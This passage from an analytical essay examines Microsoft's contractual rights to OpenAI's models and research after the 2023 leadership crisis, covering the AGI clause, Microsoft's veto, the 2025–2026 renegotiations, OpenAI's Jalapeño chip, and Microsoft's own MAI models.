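The result was Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026. It is for inference (running finished models), so OpenAI still needs other companies' chips for training. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of design to the middle of 2024 and the tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, to November 2025. They count about sixteen months, including hiring the first team, while OpenAI (2026) counts nine from the initial design.

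Shan and colleagues went to OpenAI's laboratory and watched some of the tests. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip they had been able to test, a remarkable result for a first attempt. They caution that OpenAI supplied the numbers, that the tests used fairly simple requests on models that were no longer the newest, and that the fairest comparison is with Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which were already reaching customers. Jalapeño was still ahead of Rubin on power efficiency and about level on cost.

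OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually over 2027, with most chips coming late that year. In late September, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that the company was keeping the chip for itself for now and expected to have its "hands full" with it for a long time. The project was going ahead, but it had not yet done much to reduce OpenAI's need for other companies' chips.

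Patel and Nishball also expected OpenAI's chip plans to be "far more immediate and realizable" inside Microsoft. That now looks doubtful. Ontiveros and colleagues rank Microsoft last in chip design among the largest cloud companies, and report that it never made its first AI chip, Maia 100, in large numbers or used it for production work. Altman's engineers might have improved that record.

Microsoft may benefit from the chip anyway. Under the October 2025 agreement, it kept its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property in data-centre hardware. Ontiveros and colleagues say this gives Microsoft access to the custom chip designs, and they think it may end up running OpenAI's models on the chips. When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Microsoft as one of the partners whose data centres would house it.

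## What did Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI entitle it to?

Altman's group could not have resumed its work with computers alone, because OpenAI owned the models the group had built and the data and programs it had used to build them. How fast the group could restart therefore depended on Microsoft's licence from OpenAI.

### Weights, code and data

Patel and Nishball wrote that Microsoft's "full legal rights and access" extended to the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, copies that OpenAI had trained further for particular uses. They were unsure about the data and code for pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's answers and adjust its weights so that it gives more of the high-scoring ones.

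With the weights, Microsoft could keep its Copilot assistants running and adapt GPT-4 to new products. But Microsoft couldn't learn from the weights how OpenAI filtered its training text or kept thousands of GPUs working on one training run, and a team needs to know both to train a larger model. Without OpenAI's data and code, Altman's group would have had to collect the data again and rewrite the software, so the estimated delay was four to six months. The group could hope to finish that quickly because its members would remember what had failed the first time.

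OpenAI engineers who moved to Microsoft could also have faced a trade-secrets claim if they had rebuilt OpenAI's confidential methods from memory, and OpenAI's board would have had strong reason to bring one. Patel and Nishball don't discuss this risk in the public part of the article. They note that the data and code were "obviously all stored on Azure", but a cloud company normally has no right to use what its customers store.

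### What Nadella and Thompson said

Nadella went further that week and said that Microsoft had all the rights, people, compute and data it needed to continue without OpenAI. He told a magazine, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," and added, "We are below them, above them, around them," as quoted in The American Bazaar. At the trial in 2026, he said he had been trying to tell customers they could count on Microsoft.

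That explanation supports a much smaller claim, because to keep Copilot working, Microsoft needed the weights and the software that runs them, but no training data. Nadella was calming customers in 2023 and defending his company in 2026, so neither account is a careful description of a contract. He also testified, as GeekWire reported, that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI. In an April 2022 email, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built the PC but licensed its operating system from Microsoft, which ended up with the better business.

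The technology analyst Ben Thompson described the licence more fully that Monday, in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*. He wrote that Microsoft had a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, "including source code and model weights". He thought one could therefore argue that Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI for nothing, with no risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

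If Thompson was right about the source code, he had answered half of the question Patel and Nishball left open, leaving only the data in doubt. But he didn't say where he got the terms, and he was probably wrong about another part of the contract that was at least as important.

### A ban on building AGI

In a footnote, Thompson wrote that the original agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own with OpenAI's technology, and that he understood the latest agreement had removed the ban. But according to Fortune (2025), the ban was in force when Microsoft set up its consumer AI unit in March 2024, and the contract also limited how much computing Microsoft could use to train a model. When OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025, it listed Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI among the changes. Thompson could still have been right if the companies dropped the ban and restored it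 within a few months of the crisis, but nothing suggests that they did.

The contractual limit is a serious problem for the article's forecast. Patel and Nishball expected the new group to build GPT-5 at Microsoft in 2024, and a model of that size might well have broken the limit, though nobody has published the number, so we can't be sure. If it had, OpenAI's remaining directors, who had just appointed a chief executive in favour of slowing AI down, would have had a contractual reason to object.

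TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban than Fortune does, covering only AGI built with OpenAI's research. Altman's group could have avoided such a ban by not using that research, but it would then have lost most of the head start that Microsoft's licence was supposed to provide.

### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so the two companies needed to agree on what AGI was. Their 36-page contract from that year, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge. The wording comes almost directly from OpenAI's Charter. It describes a goal reasonably well, but two companies could argue for years about whether a particular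 system meets it.

The 2023 agreement added a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to that report, AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

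According to TechRepublic, if OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to all later ones. TechRepublic describes the profit threshold as a second way to trigger the clause, while The Information describes it as a limit on what the board could declare.

Neither version would have helped the board much in November 2023. OpenAI's revenue that year was $2 billion, so $100 billion in profit was a long way off, and few people would have accepted that GPT-4 outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Even if the board had successfully declared AGI, Microsoft would have kept GPT-4. The board could have withheld only future models, and if the researchers had left, OpenAI would have struggled to make any.

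### A veto over "Major Decisions"

Microsoft had no board seat, but its first investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found among the court exhibits. The public part of the article doesn't mention these rights. Major Decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so none of these decisions could be made without its consent.

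Dismissing the chief executive evidently didn't count as a major decision, since the board did it without asking Microsoft. Microsoft also couldn't use a veto to reinstate Altman. But the veto would have mattered a great deal if the staff had left, because without researchers OpenAI would probably have had to merge with a rival, restructure or wind itself up, and Microsoft could have blocked any of these. This is better support for the article's view that OpenAI depended on Microsoft than the guess that lawyers might recover GPUs.

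The memo dates from 2019, but Microsoft's approval rights were still in force six years later. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up its capped-profit structure. Michael Wetter, who works on acquisitions and investments at Microsoft, testified that the rights covered the change.

A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could hold up both the restructuring and the money. On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle the terms.

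The main dispute was over OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A low figure probably suited Microsoft because its profits from OpenAI were capped, and a capped claim is worth a larger share of a less valuable company. The memorandum gave Microsoft 32.5%, which the SoftBank round diluted to about 27%. The final deal implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion and removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

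Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal on new computing business. Its veto gave it a strong position in the negotiations, but it owned a large stake in OpenAI and would have lost money if the restructuring had failed.

### The new terms

Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and now include models made after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, end in 2030, or earlier if AGI arrives first. A panel of independent experts must now verify any declaration of AGI, which OpenAI could previously make alone.

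Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. It does not include model weights, architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning models. The exclusion benefits Microsoft, because Microsoft keeps its rights to these things after its rights to research IP end.

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, Microsoft (2026) said that it "maintains its exclusive license" and that nothing had changed. On 27 April, Microsoft announced that the licence would be non-exclusive. Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models through 2032, but it can't stop OpenAI from licensing them to others, and OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud.

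| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence to pre-AGI technology | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Yes | Until AGI | No |
| Research IP | Terms not public | Through 2030 or until verified AGI, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | No change announced |
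| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's IP | No change announced |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Terms not public | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The AGI clause has lost most of its force, though one part of it may survive. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Exclusivity, which a finding of AGI would have ended, is over, and the October agreement had already protected Microsoft's access to later models. But neither company has said whether a finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's rights to research IP before 2030. Willison concluded in April 2026 that the clause was dead, and The Verge agreed, but both relied on the rule about payments, which doesn't cover those rights.

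### How far the new terms explain the old ones

Both announcements are the companies' own short public summaries of what Microsoft held two or three years after the crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "retains" its rights to weights, architecture and fine-tuning code, so Microsoft must have had them before then. This fits what Patel and Nishball wrote about GPT-4's weights and what Thompson wrote about source code. But the companies could have added some of these rights after November 2023.

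OpenAI also wrote that it was extending Microsoft's rights to 2032. This implies that the earlier rights had an end date, which seems to conflict with Thompson's "perpetual" licence. Both accounts could be right if Microsoft's right to new models expired but it could keep the ones it already had for ever. The difference would hardly have mattered in 2023, since GPT-4 was covered either way.

The new terms don't settle the question Patel and Nishball asked. OpenAI's list includes fine-tuning code, which may cover some reinforcement learning code, but it leaves out pre-training code and training data. Pre-training code could count as a confidential method, in which case Microsoft has it until 2030 at the latest. Training data is harder to fit into any of the categories, so Nadella's claim to have the data is still the least supported part of what he said that week. If he was wrong, Patel and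 Nishball's longer estimate was the better one.

### A licence without the team

After the crisis, Microsoft kept the licence but didn't get the team, so what followed is a partial test of Patel and Nishball's claim that "Talent is everything".

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was running the start-up Inflection AI, along with most of Inflection's staff. It paid for a licence to Inflection's models but did not buy the company. Patel and Nishball had described Microsoft doing much the same with OpenAI four months earlier, in "Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team".

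The ban on AGI research and the limit on model size restricted what Suleyman's team could do. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he told Fortune. Nine days after the October 2025 agreement ended the ban, he announced a "superintelligence" team. In April 2026 he said its first frontier-class language models were still a year or two away, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*.

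Microsoft progressed faster than that. In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman 2026) introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model that people preferred to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. A Microsoft model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan 2026) reported that by July Microsoft was using its own models for some app features that had run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

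On 15 October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). A base model has been through pre-training only, so his comparison covers only the first stage of training. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that investors barely reacted.

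In finished products, Microsoft competes mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. On one cybersecurity benchmark, a small specialised model beat GPT-6 Astra at less than 2% of the cost per task. But Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1, from June, as its reasoning model, so the company had apparently not yet turned MAI-Base-2 into a general-purpose model that could rival OpenAI's best.

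Patel and Nishball were right that a licence can't replace researchers. Microsoft had OpenAI's weights and bought more of Nvidia's leading GPUs in 2024 than anyone else, yet it took more than two and a half years to produce a base model that could compete with OpenAI's. The contract caused part of that delay, though, and Microsoft had little reason to hurry while it could use OpenAI's models in its own products.

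Suleyman's team needed about a year once the restrictions ended, whereas Patel and Nishball had estimated that OpenAI's own researchers would need more than a year to recover at a start-up. The comparison is imperfect because Suleyman's team had been working since 2024 and had far more money and compute than a start-up. Still, it suggests that a good team with enough compute could do much of what Patel and Nishball thought required OpenAI's people.

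Microsoft's access to OpenAI may also have helped. Suleyman writes that his lab trained its models from scratch, without distillation (training one model on another's outputs). But he also told staff that his comparisons drew on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. A team that knows how a rival built its models, and how much computing power each one took, can avoid some failed experiments without distilling them.
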